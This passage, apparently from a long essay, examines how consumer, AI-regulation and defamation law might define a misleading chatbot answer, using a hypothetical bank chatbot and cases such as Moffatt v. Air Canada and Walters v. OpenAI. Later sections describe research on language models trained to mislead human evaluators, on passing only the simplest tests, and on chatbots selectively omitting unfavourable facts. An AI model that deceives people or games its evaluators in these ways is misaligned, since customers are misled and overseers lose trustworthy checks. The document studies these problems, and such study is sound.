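If the bank advertises that its chatbot is as good as a qualified adviser, it is making a claim about an AI product, and a regulator can judge that like a claim about any other product. In 2024, for instance, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The sentence about the Harbour Fund, by contrast, is a claim made by an AI product, which nobody at the bank wrote and perhaps nobody there has read.

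The FTC's 1983 test does not depend on anyone's intent, so it can apply to a statement with no human author. It is less clear how keen the agency is to apply the test to AI-written text. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose software could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review with invented details. In December 2025 it set the order aside, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. That law's ban on misleading practices has no exception for chatbots.

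### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the page introducing the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. A recent package of changes delayed other parts of the Act but not this article, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The full text of the guidelines, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), explains how officials should apply the article but does not bind the courts.

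Under Article 50(1), a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague label such as "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough. But the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, so the bank's chatbot would probably need them.

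Customers learn the source of an answer from the notice, but one who has seen it three times can still conclude that the Harbour Fund has a long record. The Commission notes that consumer law still applies alongside Article 50, so the directive on unfair commercial practices governs what the answer itself conveys.

### When the AI is obvious

A company does not have to give the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Consumer law describes the average consumer in the same words, and the Commission wants officials to interpret them consistently with that law. Under paragraph 44 of the guidelines, the company first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not have in mind. It then considers how informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. The expected level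 is lower if the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and may be higher if the audience is purely professional.

In paragraph 45 the Commission adds that there must be almost no doubt that the average person would recognize the AI. Knowing that chatbots exist does not mean that people can tell when they are using one. This is a demanding version of the average consumer test, but the same paragraph also says a company cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious.

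The two paragraphs can give different answers. Suppose two chatbots carry no notice and each has 1,000 users.

| Who can use the chatbot | Users aged 75 or over who recognize the AI | Other users who recognize it | All users who recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals only | No users of this age | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |
| The general public | 10 of 20 | 970 of 980 | 98% |

The public chatbot does not qualify under paragraph 45, because half of its older users cannot tell that it is an AI. Under paragraph 44 alone, both chatbots might seem to qualify, since the average user of either one recognizes the AI and the 20 older people lower the expected level of the public audience only slightly. The Commission still refers to the average person, but in this case the least observant group decides the result.

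One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to read the exception as applying only when the AI is obvious to every foreseeable group. This reading fits the Commission's example of a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, which qualifies because players of all kinds, including vulnerable ones, know that no other human is taking part. It fits the Act less well, because the Act refers to one reasonably circumspect person and does not mention checking each group separately. A company that lost the exception because of 20 users could therefore ask a court to follow the Act's wording instead, and only the CJEU can settle what that wording means.

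### Deep fakes and people who are easy to fool

The Commission does not use the average-person test for deep fakes. Article 50(4) requires a business that makes a deep fake with AI to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles real people, places or things and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Harbour Fund answer is not a deep fake because the definition does not cover text, but an AI-generated video of the bank's chief executive saying the same sentence probably would be.

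In paragraph 115 the Commission says that a business judging whether the video falsely appears authentic has to consider the different kinds of people who are likely to see it, rather than a hypothetical average person. It may be enough that the video would fool children, older people or people who know little about AI. The Act gives some support for this, since its rule on chatbots describes a well-informed and circumspect person, while its definition of a deep fake refers only to "a person".

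Suppose 1,000 customers watch the video, and 60 of the 200 aged 75 or over think the chief executive really recorded it, as do eight of the other 800. That is 6.8% of the audience, less than the smallest share the FTC has accepted in an advertising case. The bank would not need a label under an average-person test, but it probably would under paragraph 115, which does not require the viewers' mistake to be reasonable. The bank therefore could not reply that the 60 should have looked more closely.

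A rule that protected everyone who might be fooled would cover almost anything. The FTC illustrated this with Danish pastry, which a few people may believe is always made in Denmark. The European Commission avoids the problem partly by requiring a deep fake to have a realistic subject. A video of mice arguing about cheese would not count, although a three-year-old might believe it. A business that posts a video on a page for subscribers also does not have to plan for strangers who copy it and post it elsewhere.

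Protecting the least observant people is easier to justify when the remedy is a notice or a label. The 932 viewers who were not fooled by the chief executive lose very little by seeing a label they did not need. They would lose more if the same rule let a regulator prohibit any answer that confused a small group, because some of those answers would be useful to everyone else.

### Manipulation under Article 5

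Some AI systems are illegal in the EU even if the company labels them clearly. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

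The phrase about material distortion in Article 5 of the AI Act resembles the one in the directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, C(2025) 5052, draw on consumer law to explain the phrase and exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Unlike Article 5, the directive does not require significant harm, so a practice can illegally mislead consumers without violating Article 5.

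Article 5 would almost certainly not cover one incomplete sentence that costs a customer 400 dollars. The case would be stronger if the system had learned which customers trust investments with a long record and kept mentioning the Harbour Fund's past to them until some invested their life savings. Because Article 5 refers to "a person or a group of persons", the bank could not defend that system by showing that it did not influence the average customer.

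### Relying on an airline's chatbot

A customer who knows that an answer comes from a chatbot may still be entitled to rely on it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province, considered this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets totalling 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

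The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which uses both kinds of imagined person. The customer must show that the company failed to take reasonable care to make its statement accurate and not misleading, which tests the company as an actor, and that the customer relied on the statement reasonably, which tests the customer as an audience. The customer must also show that the company owed them a duty of care and that relying on the statement caused them a loss.

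Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on another page. Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded damages of 650.88 dollars, plus interest and fees.

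The case became widely known, but the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without providing a copy of them. The decision does not mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it does not establish how such a warning would have affected the outcome.

Its reasoning about links would still help a customer who lost money in the Harbour Fund. If Moffatt did not have to open the page about bereavement fares, it is hard to see why the bank's customer should have to open the fund's documents. Literal truth is no defence either, because a misleading statement is enough. Proving the loss might be harder. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and the bank's customer would have to persuade a court that they would not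 have bought a two-year-old fund.

### Do people take a chatbot's answers as fact?

An airline should know its own fares, but it is less obvious that people should believe a general-purpose chatbot's answer about a stranger. Whether they should has become a central question in American defamation suits. Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation, and a company can defend itself by arguing that no reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact.

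In 2023 two American law professors, Eugene Volokh and Orin Kerr, disagreed about whether this defence should work for chatbots. Volokh argued in a draft paper that chatbots' answers reasonably appear to state facts. OpenAI had publicized ChatGPT's exam scores, and companies were building such models into search engines, presumably because people thought the models were fairly reliable. He wrote that newspapers are liable for defamation even though everyone knows they make mistakes too. He thought his argument was particularly strong when an answer used definite language and supposed quotations from respected publications.

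Kerr's reply appears in *Are AI Program Outputs Reasonably Perceived as Factual?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog that Volokh founded. Kerr objected that the test concerns what ordinary observers think, not what a company's business depends on. In his view, nobody could use ChatGPT for five minutes without noticing that it gets facts wrong. When he asked it for his own biography in January 2023, the answer listed a law school he had not attended and a job with a judge he had never worked for.

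Kerr is right that a company's marketing does not determine what readers believe, although it can influence what they expect. But his own evidence is weaker than it looks, because he noticed the mistakes when reading about himself, and he knew the facts. A stranger would have seen a fluent biography with nothing obviously wrong. Kerr was also describing a chatbot from early 2023, and people who use more accurate systems every day may have learned to trust them.

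People can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still believe a particular answer. An employer might think that a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong. If it tells her that a job applicant once stole from a charity, and she has no other information, she may think it 80% likely that he did, and hire someone else. Even if a warning raised her estimate of the error rate to two in five, she would still think he had probably stolen.

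### A journalist who had reasons to doubt

In May 2025, the first American court to examine the question closely ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT falsely described it as a complaint against Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters then sued OpenAI.

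The test in Georgia law is whether people could have "reasonably understood" a statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have done so. Riehl had unusually good reasons for doubt. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when it was filed, according to AEI, an American think tank. He sat on the board of the foundation whose money Walters had supposedly stolen. He found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

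Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* treats OpenAI's disclaimer as effectively refuting the claim that a reasonable reader would take ChatGPT's statements as fact. That reading would protect almost any chatbot with a warning. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court did not create a general test of the "reasonable AI user" and gave significant weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT. Her narrower reading fits the facts better, because the court did not have to decide what someone who had seen only the general warning and had never heard of Walters would have believed.

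The ruling also shows that a court can imagine a reasonable reader who knows what the actual reader, Riehl, knew. This helped OpenAI, but the same approach could help a customer, such as the woman who confused the Harbour Fund with her father's old investment. A court could imagine a reasonable reader who believes what she had just told the chatbot.

Walters also lost on other grounds, including that he had not shown OpenAI was negligent. The court relied on an expert who testified that OpenAI "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce mistakes like this one. That evidence is useful, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a comparison with the rest of the industry is not enough to establish that OpenAI took reasonable care.

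### Google's disclaimers in Delaware

Google relied on *Walters* when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it. The suit concerned 22 statements that Google's AI products had allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including claims that he had shot a man in the leg and that people had accused him of raping a minor. Google did not claim that any of the statements were true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

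The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reproduces Adams's reasoning about readers. Google read *Walters* to require both that a reasonable reader could have believed the statement and that the actual recipient did believe it. Adams said that Delaware law does not require the second. On the first, the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties gathered evidence about how Riehl received the answer, and Adams had no such evidence yet. Google also argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to rely on the answers. Adams declined to consider this because nothing before her showed which warnings had appeared to which users.

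Two people approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them. Adams thought this supported an inference that some readers believed it, since the two had not dismissed it immediately. But one of them asked whether it was true, which also suggests some doubt. A survey with a control group would be better evidence than either encounter.

To show the size of the audience, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced a statement saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on its figure. The judge allowed him to use the figure for now, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff has to show only that his allegations are possible. She did not find that they were true, and Google's warnings could still defeat the claim later.

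### A search summary in Munich

A German court gave less weight to what users supposedly know about AI. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries that appear with its search results, linked two publishing companies to scams and "subscription traps", apparently because the system had confused the companies with other businesses. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop making these claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that each violation could cost Google up to 250,000 euros.

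The court had to decide whose statements the AI overviews were, because German law gives search engines some protection when they merely point to other people's pages. The editorial headnotes to Munich Regional Court I's *LG München I, Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) describe the overviews as Google's own content rather than search results. The overviews were in the system's own words and made accusations that none of the linked sources contained. The court also thought that treating them as search results would leave the victims without a legal remedy.

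At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports the court's reply that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not usually excuse whoever made it. The court added that the summaries would be pointless if people had to check them all, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. Rivers had given a similar answer to Air Canada.

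Volokh thinks an AI company could also be liable in the United States. A federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but he does not think it would apply when an AI company produces a false accusation that appears in none of its sources, because the company has helped to create the accusation.

The Munich ruling and *Walters* are not direct opposites, because the readers and the legal claims differed. Riehl was one well-informed reader who had received specific warnings, while the overviews were addressed to anyone who searched for the publishers. One overview began by confirming that a company was known for dubious business practices, and a member of the public would have had little reason to suspect a mix-up. The publishers wanted Google to stop, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault. Still, the courts seem to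 disagree about how much it matters that people know AI can be wrong.

The order is interim, as Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), so a later ruling may replace it. Google was contesting it by mid-June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### What a warning would have to do

Companies are likely to point to their warnings in other kinds of lawsuits too. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a case in which a court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a defective product or the customer used it improperly. Feldman, whom Schrager quotes, expects one of the main issues to be whether any warnings were sufficient. She distinguishes a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes from a specific one, such as a chatbot's statement that it is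 not a doctor and cannot give medical advice.

The specific warnings in *Walters* gave Riehl a reason to doubt the particular summary he received, because ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document. A general warning, by contrast, appears under good and bad answers alike, and a customer who sees it every day may stop noticing it. The Commission has the same worry about its own notices and warns companies about "banner blindness".

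Suppose the bank prints "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" under every answer. A careful customer looks up the Harbour Fund's results, finds that it has never had a losing year, and becomes more confident. The warning is about false statements, but this statement is true, and her mistake is in what she inferred from it. Even a reader as sceptical as Riehl could make the same mistake after checking every word of the answer.

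A warning could help if it addressed that belief. The chatbot might say it does not know how long the fund has existed, or that the fund's record is too short to show how it would perform in a bad market. Either statement would give the customer a reason to ask for the opening date. But the bank already knows the date, so stating it would be simpler.

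## Can these standards define a misleading AI output?

A court has to decide only whether a particular answer was unlawful. A bank that wants to keep its chatbot from misleading customers needs a definition it can apply to thousands of answers, most of which no court will ever see. The legal tests suggest this one:

> An AI output misleads if, in ordinary use, it would probably give a reasonable member of its foreseeable audience a false and material impression.

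The definition works better if it includes the American rule about significant minorities, so that an output misleads if enough reasonable readers would probably form the false belief, even if most would not. If "probably" meant that most reasonable readers would form it, the Harbour Fund answer would not count as misleading, because only 22% of readers did. How many readers are enough depends on what the test is for.

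### Proposals that come close

Rane wants AI researchers to make the reasonable person standard an explicit goal. Drawing on contract cases such as *Embry*, she thinks the main question about an AI system's words will be how a reasonable person could have interpreted them, since it is hard to say what intent would mean for a model. She also wants researchers to study both the kinds and the number of mistakes a model makes, because people can notice and work around some mistakes more easily than others. She does not use these ideas to define a misleading output.

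In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) describe a harm they call careless speech. It is an answer to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as truthful, but that has at least one of several listed defects. These include factual errors, one-sided sources and missing signs of uncertainty. Another is leaving vital context out of a strictly correct answer, as the Harbour Fund answer does. The average user's view determines only whether the answer comes across as factual, so an accurate answer without references could count as careless speech even if it misled nobody. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and they propose a new one that would require providers of general-purpose models to reduce careless speech.

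In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) would like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but think this goal is too vague to enforce. They propose a narrower standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. The Harbour Fund answer would probably meet this standard because it is true. For such cases, they suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a well-informed outsider would call the chatbot's answers misleading. A truthful chatbot would have to say yes, but a customer who already believes the fund is old has no reason to ask.

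*Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to label answers as reasonable, neutral or unreasonable by the standard of a prudent, law-abiding person. The prompt applies this standard to the chatbot's conduct and does not mention what a reader would come to believe.

| Proposal | What counts against an answer | Role of the audience | The Harbour Fund answer |
|---|---|---|---|
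| Rane | Words or conduct outside what people can reasonably expect | Interprets the words | Probably fails |
| Wachter and colleagues | A listed defect in an apparently factual answer | Decides whether the answer seems factual | Fails, as incomplete |
| Evans and colleagues | A negligent falsehood | Helps to settle what the words mean | Probably passes |
| *Emergent Alignment* | Negligence, recklessness or illegality | None | Depends on the labelling model |

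The candidate definition is an attempt to specify precisely the goal that Evans and colleagues set aside, by measuring what an audience believes.

### Mistakes and deception

Applying the definition doesn't require knowing what a chatbot intends. One objection is that it therefore treats an innocent mistake like a deception. Suppose one bank's chatbot gives a wrong opening date because of a typing error in a database, and another bank's chatbot leaves out opening dates whenever they would discourage a sale. The two might mislead the same number of customers, but the second is more worrying because its omissions all favour the bank.

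The definition cannot distinguish between these chatbots, but it does not have to, because whether an answer misleads is a separate question from why it does. Evans and colleagues suggest a way to study why an answer misleads without looking for intentions. They call a false statement a lie if the system has selected it for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. The sign of a lie is that the system's statements depend closely on what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all on the facts.

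A tester could extend this idea to omissions by asking the second chatbot about 100 old funds and 100 new ones. If it gives the age of 90 old funds but only 15 new ones, the omissions are probably not random. If it gives the age of 50 in each group, they look more random. Customers asking about new funds would be at risk in both cases, but a database correction or a reminder to give each fund's age might be enough only if the omissions are random. If they are not, the developer would also have to find out what in the chatbot's training rewards them.

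A test of honesty, which compares what the system says with what it believes, would be a poor substitute. Evans and colleagues point out that if developers reward a system both for being honest and for saying something false, it may learn to believe the falsehood. They also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is untrue. The bank's chatbot would be in her position if nobody had told it when the Harbour Fund opened. It would honestly report that the fund had never had a losing year and would mislead just as many people.

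### Readers who differ

The developer has to describe the reasonable reader without assuming whether that reader would be misled, or the definition becomes circular. This seems manageable for a bank's app. The reader might be an adult customer who reads the answer once on a phone and knows that investments can lose money, but doesn't know when this fund opened.

These standards are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose foreseeable audience ranges from retired fund managers to teenagers in dozens of countries. Rane warns that one place's standard of reasonableness may not suit another. A system that American engineers built to spot poachers in African national parks might not distinguish a poacher from a farmer shooting a predator that attacks his livestock. Similarly, in a country where people mostly know funds as a kind of savings account, readers might take "never had a losing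 year" as a promise.

However, the customer's question narrows the audience. Most people who ask whether a fund is safe know little about it, so finance professionals will be a small part of the audience even if many of them use the chatbot. The developer can test each answer on the kind of people likely to receive it. This would also help with a danger Evans and colleagues describe. A chatbot that adapts to each user could tell experts the truth and mislead those who know least, and the experts would never see the misleading answers.

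Reasonable people within one audience can still disagree. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), which Rane describes, two traders agreed on a shipment of cotton from a ship called Peerless, but two ships had that name and each trader said he meant a different one. The court found both meanings reasonable and would not enforce the contract. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether someone "carries" a gun that is in his car. The majority searched newspapers and found that about a third of uses of "carry" fitted its broad reading. Justice Ginsburg replied that the other two thirds presumably did not.

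Rane wonders whether an interpretation could be reasonable if only one person in 100 shared it. Judges have to worry about this because they usually must choose one meaning and hold someone to it. A developer can take both meanings seriously because it can simply rewrite the sentence.

Evans and colleagues would combine the meanings into one score. If "biggest" could mean tallest or largest by volume, the claim that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain is true on one reading and false on the other. They give each reading i a weight wᵢ, according to how likely listeners are to adopt it, and an accuracy aᵢ between 0 and 1. The score is

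w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

They propose this for ambiguous wording rather than for the conclusions people draw, but a developer might be tempted to use it for both. If 22% of readers form a false belief, the Harbour Fund answer scores 0.22 × 0 + 0.78 × 1 = 0.78. A sentence that was slightly inaccurate for everyone could get the same score. The score also combines 0.96 for the finance professionals with 0.60 for readers aged 75 or over. Reporting the share misled in each group would be more informative.

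### When nobody knows the truth

Surveys can establish what readers believe without asking whether they approve of an answer, but someone still has to determine whether those beliefs are true. The bank's records are enough to do that for the Harbour Fund. If a chatbot says that minimum wages do not reduce employment, no comparable records can settle the question, and economists disagree about it.

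The substantiation doctrine from advertising law fills part of this gap, because a confident claim without good grounds misleads readers about the evidence even if nobody can show it is false. Evans and colleagues reach a similar result through different reasoning. On questions that nobody can settle, they would treat overconfident statements as negligent and allow almost any claim that expresses enough doubt. A chatbot could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

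They also distinguish giving a probability from admitting doubt. If a chatbot says that it has considered all the evidence and that a claim is exactly 72% likely to be true, readers may conclude that they don't need to look further. That conclusion could be wrong even if 72% is a sensible estimate.

Adding caveats to everything would be one way to exploit this rule. Evans and colleagues compare the result to terms of service, which most customers ignore, and expect users to prefer systems with fewer caveats. The candidate definition partly protects against this, because a caveat that readers skip does not change their takeaway.

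The substantiation doctrine is less helpful when experts disagree about how much evidence is enough. It also suits an advertiser that makes a limited number of claims and keeps evidence for each. A chatbot's developer doesn't have evidence for every sentence the chatbot writes about history or nutrition. The developer might instead rely on the chatbot's record with similar questions. If the chatbot has answered 95% of test questions about drug doses correctly, that record somewhat supports a confident answer about a dose, but a 60% record would not. A customer would still need to know whether her question resembles those in the test.

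Another problem arises if a system knows more than the people who check it. If they reject claims they cannot verify, they lose the benefit of its knowledge, but if they accept those claims, the system is free to lie. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected this to change.

### Readers who learn to expect mistakes

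What a reasonable reader believes depends on what she expects from chatbots. Suppose chatbots become notorious for errors, and the share of readers who infer from the Harbour Fund answer that the fund has a long record falls from 22% to 5%. The same answer would now look much less misleading. A developer could therefore improve its results by making its chatbot less reliable. Wachter and colleagues leave open whether people will become more or less inclined to believe these systems as more people use them.

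Suspicion also has a cost. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, Evans and colleagues note, disbelieving the false ones means disbelieving the true ones too. A developer can detect this by also measuring how many readers learn the truth from an accurate answer. The figures for suspicious readers here are invented, as is the 90%:

| Readers | Believe the fund has a long record, after the original answer | Believe the fund is two years old, after the answer that says so |
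|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 22% | 90% |
| Suspicious | 5% | 40% |

The last column shows that the chatbot had become much less useful, though someone who looked only at the middle column would think it had improved.

Another response is to set what readers are entitled to expect, regardless of what they have learned from experience. Rane thinks the law already does this in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A person with a history of carelessness has to meet the same standard as everyone else, and she argues that the known erratic behaviour of AI models is no excuse either.

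Under the consumer expectations test in American product liability law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so low expectations could protect a bad product. Courts can also consider whether the maker failed to use a reasonable alternative design, a test that does not depend on expectations in the same way. For the Harbour Fund, the alternative is the answer with the opening date. This test would add a question about the bank's conduct, but it would stop the bank from benefiting from its chatbot's poor reputation.

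Evans and colleagues want the standard to rise automatically as AI improves, so they would call a false statement negligent if other AI systems could have recognized it as likely to be false. If a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one kind, for example, evaluators can check what other sales chatbots would say about it. Evans and colleagues admit that this fails if all the chatbots have similar incentives and make similar claims. Comparing the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* with one another would have had the same problem, because it would have suggested that nobody needed a radio. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

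### Persuasion

So far, knowing that AI wrote a message does not seem to make people much harder to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

In the researchers' own experiments, people discussed British policy questions in online text chats with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

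The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The kinds of persuader that made more claims were also more persuasive.

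People were very bad at noticing which claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Knowing more about the topic did not protect people from the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which was 5.4 points among relatively knowledgeable people and 7.0 points among less knowledgeable ones.

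These results are a problem for a definition whose reasonable reader catches false claims. Such a reader would form the right belief where most real people would not, so answers that mislead most people would not count as misleading. The problem is much smaller if the imagined reader spots false claims about as well as ordinary people do, which is another reason to idealize her only moderately.

But Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion, not false beliefs. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after reading 37 claims may have learned something. The definition does not cover even relentless persuasion if it leaves people with no false belief. If the bank's chatbot sold the Harbour Fund by burying the opening date among 36 flattering facts, it would mislead only those who missed the date. A tester would have to show readers the whole conversation to find out whether they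 missed it, because each message might look harmless by itself.

The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide about an investment today. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after the conversation, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect any difference, but the first donations had already been made.

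### Training on what evaluators believe

A test can also stop working because a developer trains a system to pass it. Experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2024 seemed to show this happening under ordinary training, with the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rising from 41.0% to 65.1%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that many of the results may be due largely to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The reported rise is therefore not reliable evidence of what normal training does.

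Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it. For example, in the programming part of the original study, Wen and colleagues had noticed that people checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, which a program can do while failing the rest.

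A survey of takeaways has the same weakness if the questions never change. Suppose the bank always asks readers whether they think the fund is old, and trains its chatbot until almost nobody does. The chatbot might have learned to mention the date, or it might have learned to stop talking about the fund's record and stress the bank's own long history, leading readers to believe the bank guarantees the fund. The survey wouldn't detect that belief because none of its questions are about guarantees.

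The bank could reduce the risk by starting with an open question, changing the later ones, and keeping some surveys out of the training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model is given a label for how strict its evaluator is, and developers then use the strict label when they run the model. In one experiment, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, only six of the nine training runs produced the intended behaviour, so a developer could not rely on the method.

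Other goals can interfere too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A bank that trained its chatbot to be friendlier would have to test the chatbot's answers again.

### Lawful answers and good answers

The law tolerates some misunderstanding because almost any sentence will confuse somebody. A developer who can choose between two wordings has less reason to tolerate it. Rane calls reasonableness only a lower bound when the police or courts rely on algorithms, because their decisions can do so much harm. A similar argument applies to a bank's chatbot that advises people about their savings. A court might allow an answer even when the bank could easily have given a better one.

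The size of the audience also matters. Suppose an answer from a popular chatbot has a net deception rate of 0.5%, far below the 10% or 15% that satisfied the court in *Firestone*. If 20 million people read it, it would give 100,000 of them a false belief. Wachter and colleagues worry about small errors for this reason. Each may do little damage, but people repeat them, developers train new models on them, and only experts are likely to notice them.

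An ordinary survey cannot detect such a small effect. With 1,000 readers in each group and 6% of the control group holding the false belief, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points. The developer would need about 37,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Recruiting that many readers for one answer is unrealistic, but the developer could pool the results for 40 answers with the same possible flaw, such as praising a fund's past without giving its age.

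How misleading an answer is matters as well as how often it misleads. Evans and colleagues fear that a developer who simply averages accuracy scores will let many half-truths outweigh a clear lie. They suggest calculating the seriousness of each claim as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

where a higher value of a gives more weight to the worst claims. If a is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If a is 3, each half-truth counts for only 0.125, and it takes eight of them to equal one falsehood.

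Courts are wary of expressing legal standards as numbers. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, and Nevada's Supreme Court reversed because it considered reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative". But a developer that wants to check thousands of answers in the same way has to choose some number.

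For quality control, a comparison may be more useful than a fixed limit. The bank could ask whether another wording would mislead noticeably fewer people while being just as helpful. The Harbour Fund answer would fail this test even if its net deception rate were 3 points instead of 16, because adding the date takes only a few words. The bank would have to test the new wording too, since extra words don't help readers who stop before reaching them.

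### Rating the Harbour Fund answer

The bank could apply the definition by having one group of people read the answer and report what it conveys, and another group check whether that is true. The readers should not know the fund's age. The fact-checkers should not see the answer, because they might approve it on the grounds that every word is true.

1. Before the test begins, the bank writes down who the audience is and how large an effect would make it change the answer. It chooses a limit of 5 percentage points in any group of readers.
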